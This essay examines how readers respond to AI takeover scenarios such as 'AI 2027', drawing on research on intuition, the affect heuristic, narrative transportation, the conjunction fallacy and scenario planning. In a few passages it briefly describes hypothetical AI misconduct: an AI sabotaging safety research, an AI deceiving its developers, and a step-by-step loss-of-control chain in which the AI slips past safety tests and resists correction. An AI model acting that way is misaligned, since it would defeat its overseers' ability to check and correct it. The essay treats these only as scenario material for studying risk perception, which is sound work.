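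Petty, Wegener and Briñol agree with De Neys that careful thinking can still be biased, but they dispute his claim that people always start with intuition. In their view, someone who considers a question important can think carefully from the beginning, as a minister's adviser might when reading a scenario before a meeting. De Neys acknowledged that he had overlooked the persuasion research and said he didn't deny that reasoning can begin with deliberation.

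### Feelings as a shortcut

Neither model explains much about dread. The affect heuristic, an idea associated with the psychologist Paul Slovic, addresses it more directly. It holds that people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will tend to rate its risks as high and its benefits as low, although a technology can be both dangerous and useful. A related idea, "risk as feelings", covers cases where emotion and judgement conflict. A passenger can know that flying is safe and still be terrified, and that fear may determine whether they board. Similarly, a reader who estimates a 1% chance of AI takeover could lose sleep over it while one who estimates 30% feels nothing.

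Some of the most detailed data on feelings about AI scenarios come from Germany. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people using 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from "AI improves our health" to "AI destroys humanity". Each person rated 15 of the statements, chosen at random, on five scales, including likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the outcome would be good or bad. The researchers later put the same statements to 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and compared the two groups in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). The public's answers date from 2024 or earlier, before *AI 2027* came out and before AI agents could do a day's skilled work.

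The typical member of the public finished the survey in 9.8 minutes. They had 75 ratings to make, so they spent less than eight seconds on each one on average, even if they spent no time on the other questions, which covered personality and attitudes to technology.

People tended to rate statements they considered riskier as less useful, as the affect heuristic predicts, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements. Average ratings of risk and usefulness together accounted for about 96% of the variation in how good or bad the statements seemed overall. People's ratings of how likely a development was had no clear relationship with their ratings of how good or bad it would be.

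Brauner and colleagues also found this pattern when they compared individuals. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30. Experts might rely less on an overall feeling because they know more about particular uses of AI. But the expert group was small and mostly male, and it answered in English while the public answered in German, so knowledge may not explain all of the difference.

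The correlation doesn't prove that people used a shortcut either, because someone who thought carefully would also judge "AI destroys humanity" to be both dangerous and useless. The ratings themselves are stronger evidence that people answered quickly. On a scale from −100 to +100 for how good or bad each outcome would be, the public gave the destruction of humanity an average of −43 and AI that "supervises our private life" an average of −51. Few people would defend rating surveillance as worse than extinction after a moment's thought. Participants may have found extinction too far-fetched to feel much about, or some may not have been paying attention, although the researchers had removed 254 people who rushed, failed an attention check or didn't finish.

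Experts rated extinction −81 on average, which looks more sensible, but each expert also saw only 15 statements, so that average comes from about 25 people. The groups disagreed most about how likely extinction was. The public's average was −20, on the unlikely side of the midpoint, and the experts' was −76. These are positions on a rating scale and can't be converted into probabilities.

Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method "captures affective reactions more than deliberative reasoning". They still consider the results useful because feelings influence whether people accept a technology. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict public reactions, but no one should cite the ratings as Germans' considered views on AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) similarly points out that the rating for one of the 71 statements, on AI deciding legal cases, doesn't reveal what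 the perception of risk is based on. It proposes asking people about specific risks and benefits, and which of them they would trade for others.

Newer surveys still rely on ratings. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers nine countries, measures perceived risk by combining the answers to four questions into a single score. The questions cover job losses, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity. Someone worried about losing their job and someone worried about extinction could therefore get similar scores, and neither score would show how long the person had thought about the risk.

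### What each account predicts for a reader

None of these psychologists was writing about AI takeover stories, but their accounts imply different things about someone who reads one.

| Account | With little time | With more knowledge of AI | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | Keeps the first impression, whether dread or dismissal | Can correct a bad first impression, given time | Often moves away from the first impression |
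| Elaboration likelihood model | Relies on cues, such as who wrote the story and how long it is | Can tell strong arguments from weak ones, if motivated | Is persuaded by strong arguments and put off by weak ones |
| Affect heuristic | Judges risk and benefit by one overall feeling | Rates risk and benefit more independently | Relies less on the feeling, unless it persists |
| De Neys's working model | Gives the answer of the strongest intuition, with little confidence if a rival is close | Has better quick answers, if practice has trained them | Usually keeps the answer and can explain it better; may change if two intuitions were close |

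The accounts differ most clearly on the effect of reflection. If the standard account is right, giving readers another half hour to think should change many answers. If De Neys is right, most people will give the same answer with better reasons, and those who change will mainly be those who were unsure at the start. In that case, a facilitator might hear more sophisticated arguments after a discussion but see little change in anyone's conclusions.

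The German surveys can't settle this because Brauner and colleagues didn't vary how much time or mental capacity people had. A two-response experiment could, but it would need very short scenarios. Someone who spends an hour reading *AI 2027* can deliberate throughout, even if they then have only five seconds to answer. One option would be to show people a three-sentence takeover story, ask for a quick probability estimate while they remember a pattern of dots, and then ask again without a time limit.

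Scoring the answers would be harder. The bat-and-ball problem has a correct answer, 5 cents, but nobody knows the right probability of an AI takeover, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting a flaw in the story, such as an AI system that escapes through a network its developers shut down two sentences earlier. If readers notice the flaw only in their second answer, deliberation has improved their judgement of the story, regardless of their views on AI.

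### When several futures strengthen the first one

*The Means to Reach Further* (La Fontaine, 2014), a master's project at OCAD University in Toronto, argues that presenting several futures often fails to loosen people's attachment to the one they already expect, and may even strengthen it. This default future is usually a continuation of the present with small changes. People who run scenario exercises often hope that several futures will make participants less attached to it.

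La Fontaine bases his argument on the standard two-system account. In his view, people return to the default future partly because it is the easiest to imagine. They may then invent reasons for it without realising that this ease is why they chose it. De Neys also describes people using deliberation to justify their choices, so much of the criticism of the standard account doesn't apply to La Fontaine's argument. His proposed solution, turning rash intuition into careful deliberation, is easier to criticise, because careful people can deliberate in defence of the default.

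Most of his evidence concerns the past. Neal Roese and James Olson had people read about a student who forgot to take her pills for panic attacks before an exam. In one version, the pills had reliably helped her before. Readers who considered that she might have done better with them felt more strongly that they had known the result all along. Imagining a different outcome had given them a clear cause for the real one, which made the result seem inevitable.

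In another experiment, Michael Dougherty and colleagues described a firefighter who dies in a smoky building, where smoke inhalation is the obvious explanation. When they added details that made other causes less likely, such as a cooler fire and a steel and concrete building, people became slightly more confident that smoke had killed him. La Fontaine takes this as a sign that implausible alternatives can strengthen belief in a favoured explanation. But the participants may have been reasoning well, since smoke should become more likely if a collapse or burns become less likely. The experiment shows a bias only if people gained more confidence than the new details justified, and the comparison La Fontaine reports doesn't establish that.

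La Fontaine extends findings about past events to the future by citing research suggesting that people use many of the same mental processes to remember events and to imagine them. He admits that this doesn't prove the same effects occur when people think about the future. He also cites an older finding that points the other way, in which the more alternative outcomes people considered, the less likely they thought the stated outcome had been. His claim is best read as a warning that considering more futures doesn't automatically make people more open-minded. Tests of real scenario exercises can show how often the warning applies.

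The warning fits *AI 2027* fairly well. If a reader who expects AI to improve gradually finds both of the story's endings absurd, they may become surer of gradual change because they feel they have now considered the alternatives. In De Neys's terms, neither ending competes strongly enough with the reader's default view to create the uncertainty that starts deliberation. This reader might be more troubled by a less dramatic future in which AI systems cause a serious accident and governments argue for years about what to do.

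## What does a story do to readers that an argument does not?

The elaboration likelihood model explains how people respond to arguments. Arguments support the scenario in *AI 2027*, but its readers spend most of their time following events, such as a theft, a leak and a committee vote. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* traces the division between argument and story to Aristotle, who distinguished *logos*, the domain of reason, from *pathos*, the domain of emotion and stories. People came to equate persuasion with argument and to treat stories as entertainment. In recent decades, researchers have also studied stories as a means of persuasion and developed a separate theory of how they work.

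### Getting absorbed

The theory centers on narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, in which readers focus their attention, mental imagery and feelings on its events. Researchers usually measure it by asking readers whether they could picture themselves in the scene, wanted to know what came next and felt moved.

A story can make a claim harder to dispute than an argument does. If an argument includes the premise that nobody knows how to give powerful AI systems reliable goals, a reader can ask for evidence. *AI 2027* conveys the same claim through an event, in which OpenBrain's staff discover that their AI is sabotaging safety research. To dispute the claim, a reader has to stop following the investigation, work out what general claim the event depends on, and look for reasons against it. An absorbed reader has little attention left for this, and because each event leads to the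 next, there is no obvious place to stop.

*Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos* lists three ways in which absorption in a story could change beliefs: people raise fewer counterarguments, the events feel like real experience, and the story arouses strong emotion. In the founding test of this theory, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock created a questionnaire to measure absorption and found that highly absorbed people were more likely to adopt a story's values, according to *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*.

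That pattern could also arise because people who already share a story's values may get absorbed more easily. *Empowering Stories* describes an experiment that addressed this problem by giving some people a positive review of a story and others a negative one. Through its effect on absorption, the positive review raised people's belief that they control their own lives by an estimated 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.58), and a positive review might also have changed what people expected to get out of the story.

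Whether stories persuade better than arguments is less clear. *An Experimental Test of the Persuasive Effect of Source Similarity* calls the findings equivocal, partly because researchers have had no standard way to make a story and an argument comparable. Some experiments have found that stories have no effect, or even a reversed one. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, for example, fiction about conspiracies did not persuade its audience.

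*An Experimental Test* also reports that opinions formed through absorption in a story can be strong, lasting and resistant to counterarguments, even when people haven't processed the message carefully. Asking readers for their opinions again a month later is therefore a less reliable way to identify the careful ones, because someone who still expects an AI takeover may simply remember the story well.

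### Stories about one's own life

The main characters in most AI scenarios are engineers, executives and officials, jobs that most readers don't have. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested stories with the participant as the main character. They wanted to increase psychological closeness, which is how near an event feels in time, place, likelihood or personal relevance. The concept comes from psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope's construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely.

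Each participant first answered questions about their circumstances and routines. In the system, called the As-If Machine, one AI agent then wrote an opening in which a future event began to affect the participant. A second agent predicted the consequences, and a third turned them into a plot. The participant continued the story, and whenever they paused, a fourth agent suggested the next few words. Participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions.

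Early testers objected when the AI described feelings they didn't have, so the researchers restricted it to describing events and surroundings. In the satellite stories, typical words in the AI's contributions were "street" and "kitchen", while typical words in the participants' were "worried" and "panic". So most of the emotion in these stories came from the participants.

The first experiment, in April 2026, had 1,007 participants, selected to match the US population by age, sex and political party. The As-If Machine group wrote for six minutes about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second experiment, in August 2026, had 894 participants, and the As-If Machine group wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites.

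Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same broad topic, either a girl's recovery from cancer thanks to a new immunotherapy or a NATO workshop's account of a satellite attack. These readers could also guess what the researchers hoped to find, which helps separate the As-If Machine's effect from a wish to please the researchers. The other group used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. If people changed their answers merely because they enjoyed writing with an AI, this group should have changed theirs too.

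| Average answer | Own story on the topic | Expert-written story | Unrelated story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can imagine science cuts affecting me (1–9) | 7.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Preferred share of federal spending for the National Institutes of Health | 19.4% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Can see a satellite attack affecting my daily life (1–9) | 7.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Priority of state and local cybersecurity grants (0–100) | 74 | 62 | 62 |
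| Would vote against a candidate who cut satellite security funding (0–100) | 72 | 62 | 58 |

Compared with unrelated writing, the As-If Machine raised participants' sense of closeness to the issue by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. Most of the change came from people at the low end of the scale, so fewer participants felt that the issue had almost nothing to do with them. Support for policy rose by 0.67 standard deviations for satellites but by 0.10 for science funding, too small to distinguish from no effect. The comparison with expert-written stories showed the same pattern.

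The expert-written stories are a better guide to ordinary AI scenarios, which people read rather than write. Reading one made people feel noticeably closer to an issue but hardly changed what they wanted done about it. Compared with the unrelated-writing group, readers averaged about 0.44 standard deviations more closeness for science funding and 0.51 more for satellites, while their policy attitudes were 0.07 lower and 0.12 higher, respectively. The cancer story may have been a poor test, because it described a medical success and the questions were about funding.

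### When closeness changes opinions

Ashkinaze and colleagues think that closeness changed opinions more for satellites than for science funding because fewer people had settled views about satellites. In two years of US national news, they found 493 stories mentioning science funding and 17 mentioning satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in science-funding attitudes in the comparison groups, against 0.7% for satellites. Participants in the science experiment were about twice as likely to mention existing views or knowledge.

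Differences within the science experiment fit this explanation. The As-If Machine raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert-written story did among people who said they knew little about science funding, but the difference was zero among everyone else. However, the researchers didn't vary how settled people's views were, and the two experiments used different questions. One of the satellite "attitude" questions asked how important the issue was to the participant personally, which is close to asking how relevant it felt. That overlap can't explain the whole result, because support for spending and willingness to oppose cuts also rose.

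It is hard to say which of the two topics AI risk resembles more. People may have firm opinions about chatbots or AI companies but only vague ones about losing control of AI. If so, a personal story about an AI takeover could change opinions more than a personal story about a familiar product.

Absorption explained less of the change than personal relevance, or how close the issue felt. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the two experiments and compared the As-If Machine with the expert-written stories. They estimated that 0.15 standard deviations of its effect on attitudes came through closeness alone, 0.05 through closeness and then absorption, and almost nothing through absorption alone. Absorbed participants held more supportive attitudes, but the As-If Machine increased absorption only to the extent that it made the issue feel closer.

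This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time, so it is hard to tell which affected the others. In the science experiment, they estimated that the As-If Machine, compared with unrelated writing, raised support by 0.33 standard deviations through closeness and lowered it by 0.23 through everything else. Some other part of the exercise may have reduced support, or the model may overestimate the effect of closeness because people who already support science funding also tend to find it relevant to their lives.

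Participants' comments suggest how a personal story could get in the way of a policy message. About one in eight complaints in the science experiment came from people who had concentrated on their own predicament and thought less about funding as a policy. One in six complaints about the satellite exercise were that the story didn't explain how the attack caused the disruption or how better security could prevent it. But about a third of the positive comments on that exercise came from participants who had learned how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites.

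An AI scenario could have the same strengths and weaknesses. Someone who writes about being unable to buy food after an AI-driven cyberattack may learn how much they depend on electronic payments, but not necessarily anything about whether companies can control their AI systems.

### A close date

Writers can also try to make a risk feel near by giving it an early date. Anil Menon, a political scientist at UC Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this with 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, UC Merced, 2025). The texts described experts' predictions that AI and robots could replace workers from software engineers to nurses.

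Earlier forecast dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found that these people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group that hadn't read one, but their policy preferences didn't differ. In three earlier experiments by Zhang, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation also didn't increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

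According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible. The survey took place in March 2024, so the earliest date, 2026, was less than three years away. A nurse who read that AI might replace nurses by then could conclude from what she saw at work that it wouldn't.

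Construal-level theory can account for this, because time and likelihood are separate kinds of distance. Moving an event from 2060 to 2026 brings it closer in time, but if the date sounds absurd, the event seems less likely and so more distant in that respect. A date also gives little information about how the event would affect a particular person. The As-If Machine instead filled in details from participants' own lives.

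Some participants in the As-If Machine also rejected its 14-month wait as unrealistic, though it helped others imagine the effect of funding cuts. The two approaches differ in too many ways to compare directly. Menon and Zhang's participants read a short text about jobs, while the As-If Machine's participants spent several minutes writing about themselves. A better test would use one AI risk and vary both the date and whether the story was about the participant's own life.

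*AI 2027* combines an early date with characters who are remote from most readers. Its critics and defenders have argued at length about the date, but Menon and Zhang's results suggest that an early date may do little by itself to make the public worry or want new policies. An early date could still attract attention, which they didn't measure, and a takeover might frighten people in a way that unemployment doesn't.

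### Reminders of "killer robots"

Critics of vivid AI scenarios often blame films for people's fears. In a 2018 study, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction influences American opinion on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering.

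Young and Carpenter described the experiment for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

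Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition probably comes from real concerns about the weapons, since few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views.

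The experiment is weak evidence about AI scenarios because participants didn't watch or read a story. A question about *The Terminator* can only remind people of a story they already know, which may be why it affected only keen viewers. Those viewers may also have differed from other people in ways unrelated to films. Still, the result counts against the idea that a passing reference to killer robots is enough to frighten the public into opposing a technology.

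### Does feeling replace scrutiny or help people act?

Some critics fear that people scrutinize a story less when it absorbs them, and transportation theory supports this concern by suggesting that absorbed readers may raise fewer objections. The As-If Machine deliberately applies this idea by never arguing for a policy, partly so that participants have less to argue against. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to make an invented risk feel personal, so a feeling of closeness is not evidence that a risk is real.

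Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett (2021), in *Selecting futures*, give emotion a more useful role in decisions made under "radical uncertainty", when people can't list all the relevant outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities. A government deciding how to prepare for AI more capable than people is in roughly this position. It can't decide by calculation alone, and it would still be making a decision if it waited for certainty.

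In their account, people deal with such decisions by building a "conviction narrative". They use a story to explain the present and imagine what an action would lead to, and they respond emotionally to that future. They act when feelings that draw them towards the action, such as hope or excitement, sufficiently outweigh those that hold them back, such as anxiety. They also use the story to persuade others whose help they need.

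Conviction can be dangerous, so Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett distinguish two ways of reaching it. In an "integrated state", people commit to a plan while staying aware of their doubts and curious about evidence against it. In a "divided state", they ignore whatever doesn't fit. An Australian mining company considering an acquisition in an African country worried that it might have to pay bribes, so it checked whether other multinationals had managed to operate there without paying them. At Nokia, by contrast, senior managers knew analytically that they should question their smartphone strategy but found the consequences too upsetting to think about.

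In the Nokia example, the managers had the analysis but avoided acting on it because of how it made them feel. This complicates the usual picture, in which emotion overwhelms analysis. A minister could similarly accept an argument about AI risk but put off acting on it, and more evidence wouldn't necessarily help.

Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett rely on theory and case studies rather than an experiment. A divided state is easier to identify at Nokia after its phone business failed than in a company whose bet may still pay off. They suggest signs to look for in advance, including a narrow range of sources, little interest in alternatives and no plan for testing the main assumptions. A reader convinced by *AI 2027* could show all of these signs, and so could one convinced that AI progress is about to stall.

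As-If Machine participants disputed both small details and whole plots, so the experiments don't support the idea that emotional stories stop people from scrutinizing them. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and doubts about plausibility made up 29 of the 78 substantive complaints about that exercise. Yet policy support rose most in this experiment, so the objections didn't prevent the story from working. The doubters may not have been the people who changed their minds, or they may have thought of their objections only when the researchers asked what had been ineffective.

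The evidence for conviction narratives is also suggestive. Nearly a quarter of the positive comments on the satellite exercise were about rehearsing what to do in an attack, and participants said they were more willing to vote against politicians who cut security funding. Menon and Zhang's forecasts described a threat but no successful response to it, and concern rose without any increase in support for policy. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett's theory would predict that, but there are simpler explanations. People may have doubted the forecasts, or thought that retraining and a basic income were poor solutions even if the forecasts were right. Research on fear appeals has tested more directly whether people need to see an effective response.

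None of these experiments measured whether people had doubts about their new opinions. The As-If Machine studies asked about attitudes immediately after the writing task, so they don't show whether the changes lasted or led to action. Researchers could give some people an AI takeover story and others an argument, then ask them a week later for the best reason to doubt it and what evidence would change their minds. If the story persuaded people by suppressing scrutiny, those it convinced should find these questions harder than equally convinced people who read the argument. Story readers who could answer well and still wanted the government to act would be much closer to the integrated state.

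## Does detail make a future seem more likely than it is?

A story can make a risk feel close without making it more likely. Adding a detail to a story lowers the probability that the whole story comes true, or at best leaves it unchanged. For example, an AI system could shut down a power grid in 2031 in many ways, and only some of them involve an engineer first copying the system to a private server.

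The conjunction rule expresses this mathematically. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every future that contains both A and B also contains A. The rule holds whether or not one event causes the other. Someone who judges two events together to be more likely than one of them alone commits the conjunction fallacy.

### Better stories, higher estimates

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman think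 the students judged how well each description fitted Linda, a shortcut they call the representativeness heuristic.

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiments are closer to AI scenarios. In 1982, they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. Some estimated the chance of an outcome, and others estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. They ran a similar experiment with 245 students in Canada.

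| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

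The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers can't both be right. The forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the chance of an invasion followed by a diplomatic break, or those who read only about the break may have underestimated its chance because they didn't think of an invasion. Similarly, someone who raises their estimate of an AI takeover after reading a story could be persuaded by a good plot or correcting an oversight.

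Adding a cause seems to raise an event's perceived likelihood most when people wouldn't have thought of the cause themselves. In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. They put "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" above "killed one of his employees", even though the second covers every motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive had this effect when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely and wasn't obvious. They suspect that the oil result was smaller because people asked about falling consumption think of rising prices anyway. An AI scenario that explains why a system would deceive its developers gives many readers a motive they hadn't considered.

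Expert knowledge didn't prevent the fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank a patient's likely symptoms, an average of 91% of the answers ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Prompting people to reflect didn't prevent it either. When students were shown a correct argument and an incorrect one about Linda, 65% preferred the incorrect one, which said that she resembled a feminist more than a bank teller.

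Some people may have read "bank teller" in the Linda question as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked another group which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. But they designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make the mistake in everyday life.

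### Easy to imagine

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, gave a median of 4.7. Every "ing" word also fits the second description, but "ing" words are easier to think of.

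No AI takeover has happened, so people have to imagine one. The simulation heuristic is the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easier to imagine. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus and had some of them imagine catching it. Imagining the illness made students think they were more likely to get it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

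A detailed scenario could therefore make a future seem either more or less likely. Readers may find an AI takeover more likely if they can picture the system emailing employees and moving money, and less likely if they try to picture it designing a new weapon and can't. In both cases they have learned little about the real probability, because how easily people can picture an event depends partly on what they already know and on how well the author writes.

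*Rise of the futurists* (2020), from the American think tank Brookings, warns that planners may base all their later estimates on an initial one without reconsidering it. This error, known as anchoring, is more likely when they use a single scenario, according to the paper. The scenario planners Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack left probabilities out of their scenarios because they didn't want clients to consider only the most likely one. But La Fontaine argues that readers assign probabilities anyway, without saying so, and that nobody can then check them.

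### How several futures can add up to 158%

Presenting several scenarios causes a different problem, because people can end up giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that people will still control AI in 2040 and a 20% chance that they won't. A facilitator then asks about four separate ways of losing control: a cyberattack, a military accident, a company's secret project and a slow handover of the economy. Each sounds possible, so the person gives each one 10%. If they don't reduce the 80%, their probabilities add up to 120%.

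Psychologists call splitting a possibility into parts this way "unpacking". People often give the parts a higher total probability than they gave the whole, because they think about each part separately and forget to lower the probability of anything else. The original 20% could still have been too low, since the person may not have thought of all four routes. But a total of 120% for outcomes that exclude one another must be wrong.

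The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported this effect among experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. According to Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen.

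The experts most affected were "foxes" who specialised in the topic. Foxes are Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas, and they usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Specialist foxes may have been vulnerable because they were willing to take each scenario seriously and could easily add convincing details. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios, and their totals were less inflated.

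Dismissing scenarios still isn't a good general policy. In Tetlock and Lebow's *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject suggestions that history could easily have turned out differently. The exercise favoured people who ignored dramatic possibilities, because Canada stayed together. If Quebec had seceded, some of the inflated estimates would have looked accurate, though it would still have been impossible for the probabilities to total 158%.

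Researchers can correct the arithmetic by having people check that their estimates add up to 100%. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme that Tetlock co-led, later taught this in its scenario training, which took less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and describes the project's training as a rare exception.

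### Six steps and two other routes

An example with invented figures shows how detail can lead to errors in both directions. Suppose a story about losing control of AI has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses AI to do most of its research | 80% | 80% |
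| The AI develops goals its makers didn't intend | 80% | 64% |
| Safety tests miss this | 80% | 51% |
| Businesses and governments come to rely on the AI | 80% | 41% |
| The AI resists attempts to change it | 80% | 33% |
| People fail to regain control | 80% | 26% |

A reader who finds every step of a story likely may feel that the whole story is likely. But if the story depends on six steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, it has only about a 26% chance of coming true (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The same arithmetic applies to hopeful stories. A plan for keeping AI under control that depends on six such steps also has about a 26% chance of working as written.

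The opposite mistake is to conclude that people have only a 26% chance of losing control. Suppose there is also a 15% chance that armed forces hand decisions to AI during a war and can't take them back, and a 10% chance that people gradually give up control of the economy without any AI system rebelling. If only one of the three routes can happen, their probabilities can be added:

26% + 15% + 10% = 51%

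Losing control is now slightly more likely than not, although each story that illustrates it will probably never happen. If a critic proves that safety tests would always catch the AI in the six-step story, that rules out the story, but the other two routes still add up to a 25% chance of losing control.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by imagining scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Their example was a careful plan, which can succeed in one way and fail in many. A government might therefore be too confident in its AI safety plan because it can describe how the plan would succeed but has no single convincing story of how it would fail.

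Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead people if they don't estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Regaining control from an AI might seem easy today, but the last probability has to describe a world where the first five steps have happened and businesses and governments depend on a system that is resisting them. The result also looks precise but depends heavily on six guesses. If each step had a 90% chance, the whole story would have a 53% chance, but at 70% each it would have only a 12% chance.

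### Writing out a policy

Despite these problems, detail has uses. Tversky and Kahneman point out that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" can be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although it is less likely to be right. The narrower forecast tells people more and is easier to prove wrong. The same trade-off applies to the details in *AI 2027*.

Writing out each step can also reveal gaps in a plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes that anyone recommending an AI policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether any government or company is acting against its own interests for no reason. If no plausible scenario comes out well, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

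The team says it found a gap in its own plans this way. While writing a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. Much of the technology for this didn't exist. The team revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it, and also changed its own policy priorities.

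Another example is retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, which may sound sensible because workers have found new kinds of jobs after earlier waves of automation. But in a scenario where AI can do all office work, displaced workers might move into manual jobs just as AI researchers solve robotics. The policy's supporters would then have to explain which jobs people were retraining for and how long those jobs would last.

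The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits when bidding for a contract. A client can reasonably reject a firm that can't produce a blueprint, though having one doesn't prove that the firm deserves the contract. The comparison is limited, because an engineer can calculate whether a building will stand, while a scenario's author decides what everyone in it does. An author could make a poor policy succeed by writing in an unusually wise president. The team therefore suggests asking how far the author had to depart from the expected future for a minor policy to make a difference.

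### Objections to scenario scrutiny

The team lists several weaknesses in its proposal. A scenario doesn't show which claims its author is confident about and which are guesses, and a sentence such as "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward in a story. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Authors can also become more confident without noticing what they still don't understand. The team suggests the biggest risk may be relying too much on one scenario, and mentions the simulation heuristic as a reason authors might overestimate how likely that scenario is. It recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would work in many of them.

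One reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected to assuming that governments follow their interests, because US tariffs and export controls seemed to depend on ego or whim. A co-author replied that the assumption was only a check, and that a plan could still rely on a president acting irrationally if its supporters gave a good reason to expect it.

Another reader argued that many scenarios assume someone has the authority to pause AI development or enforce an agreement when nobody does. This is a serious problem for the method, because a sentence such as "the two countries agree to a pause" can sound specific while leaving out who would enforce it. More detail about the negotiations would make the scene more convincing without supplying that information. An author could find the problem by asking how enforcement would work.

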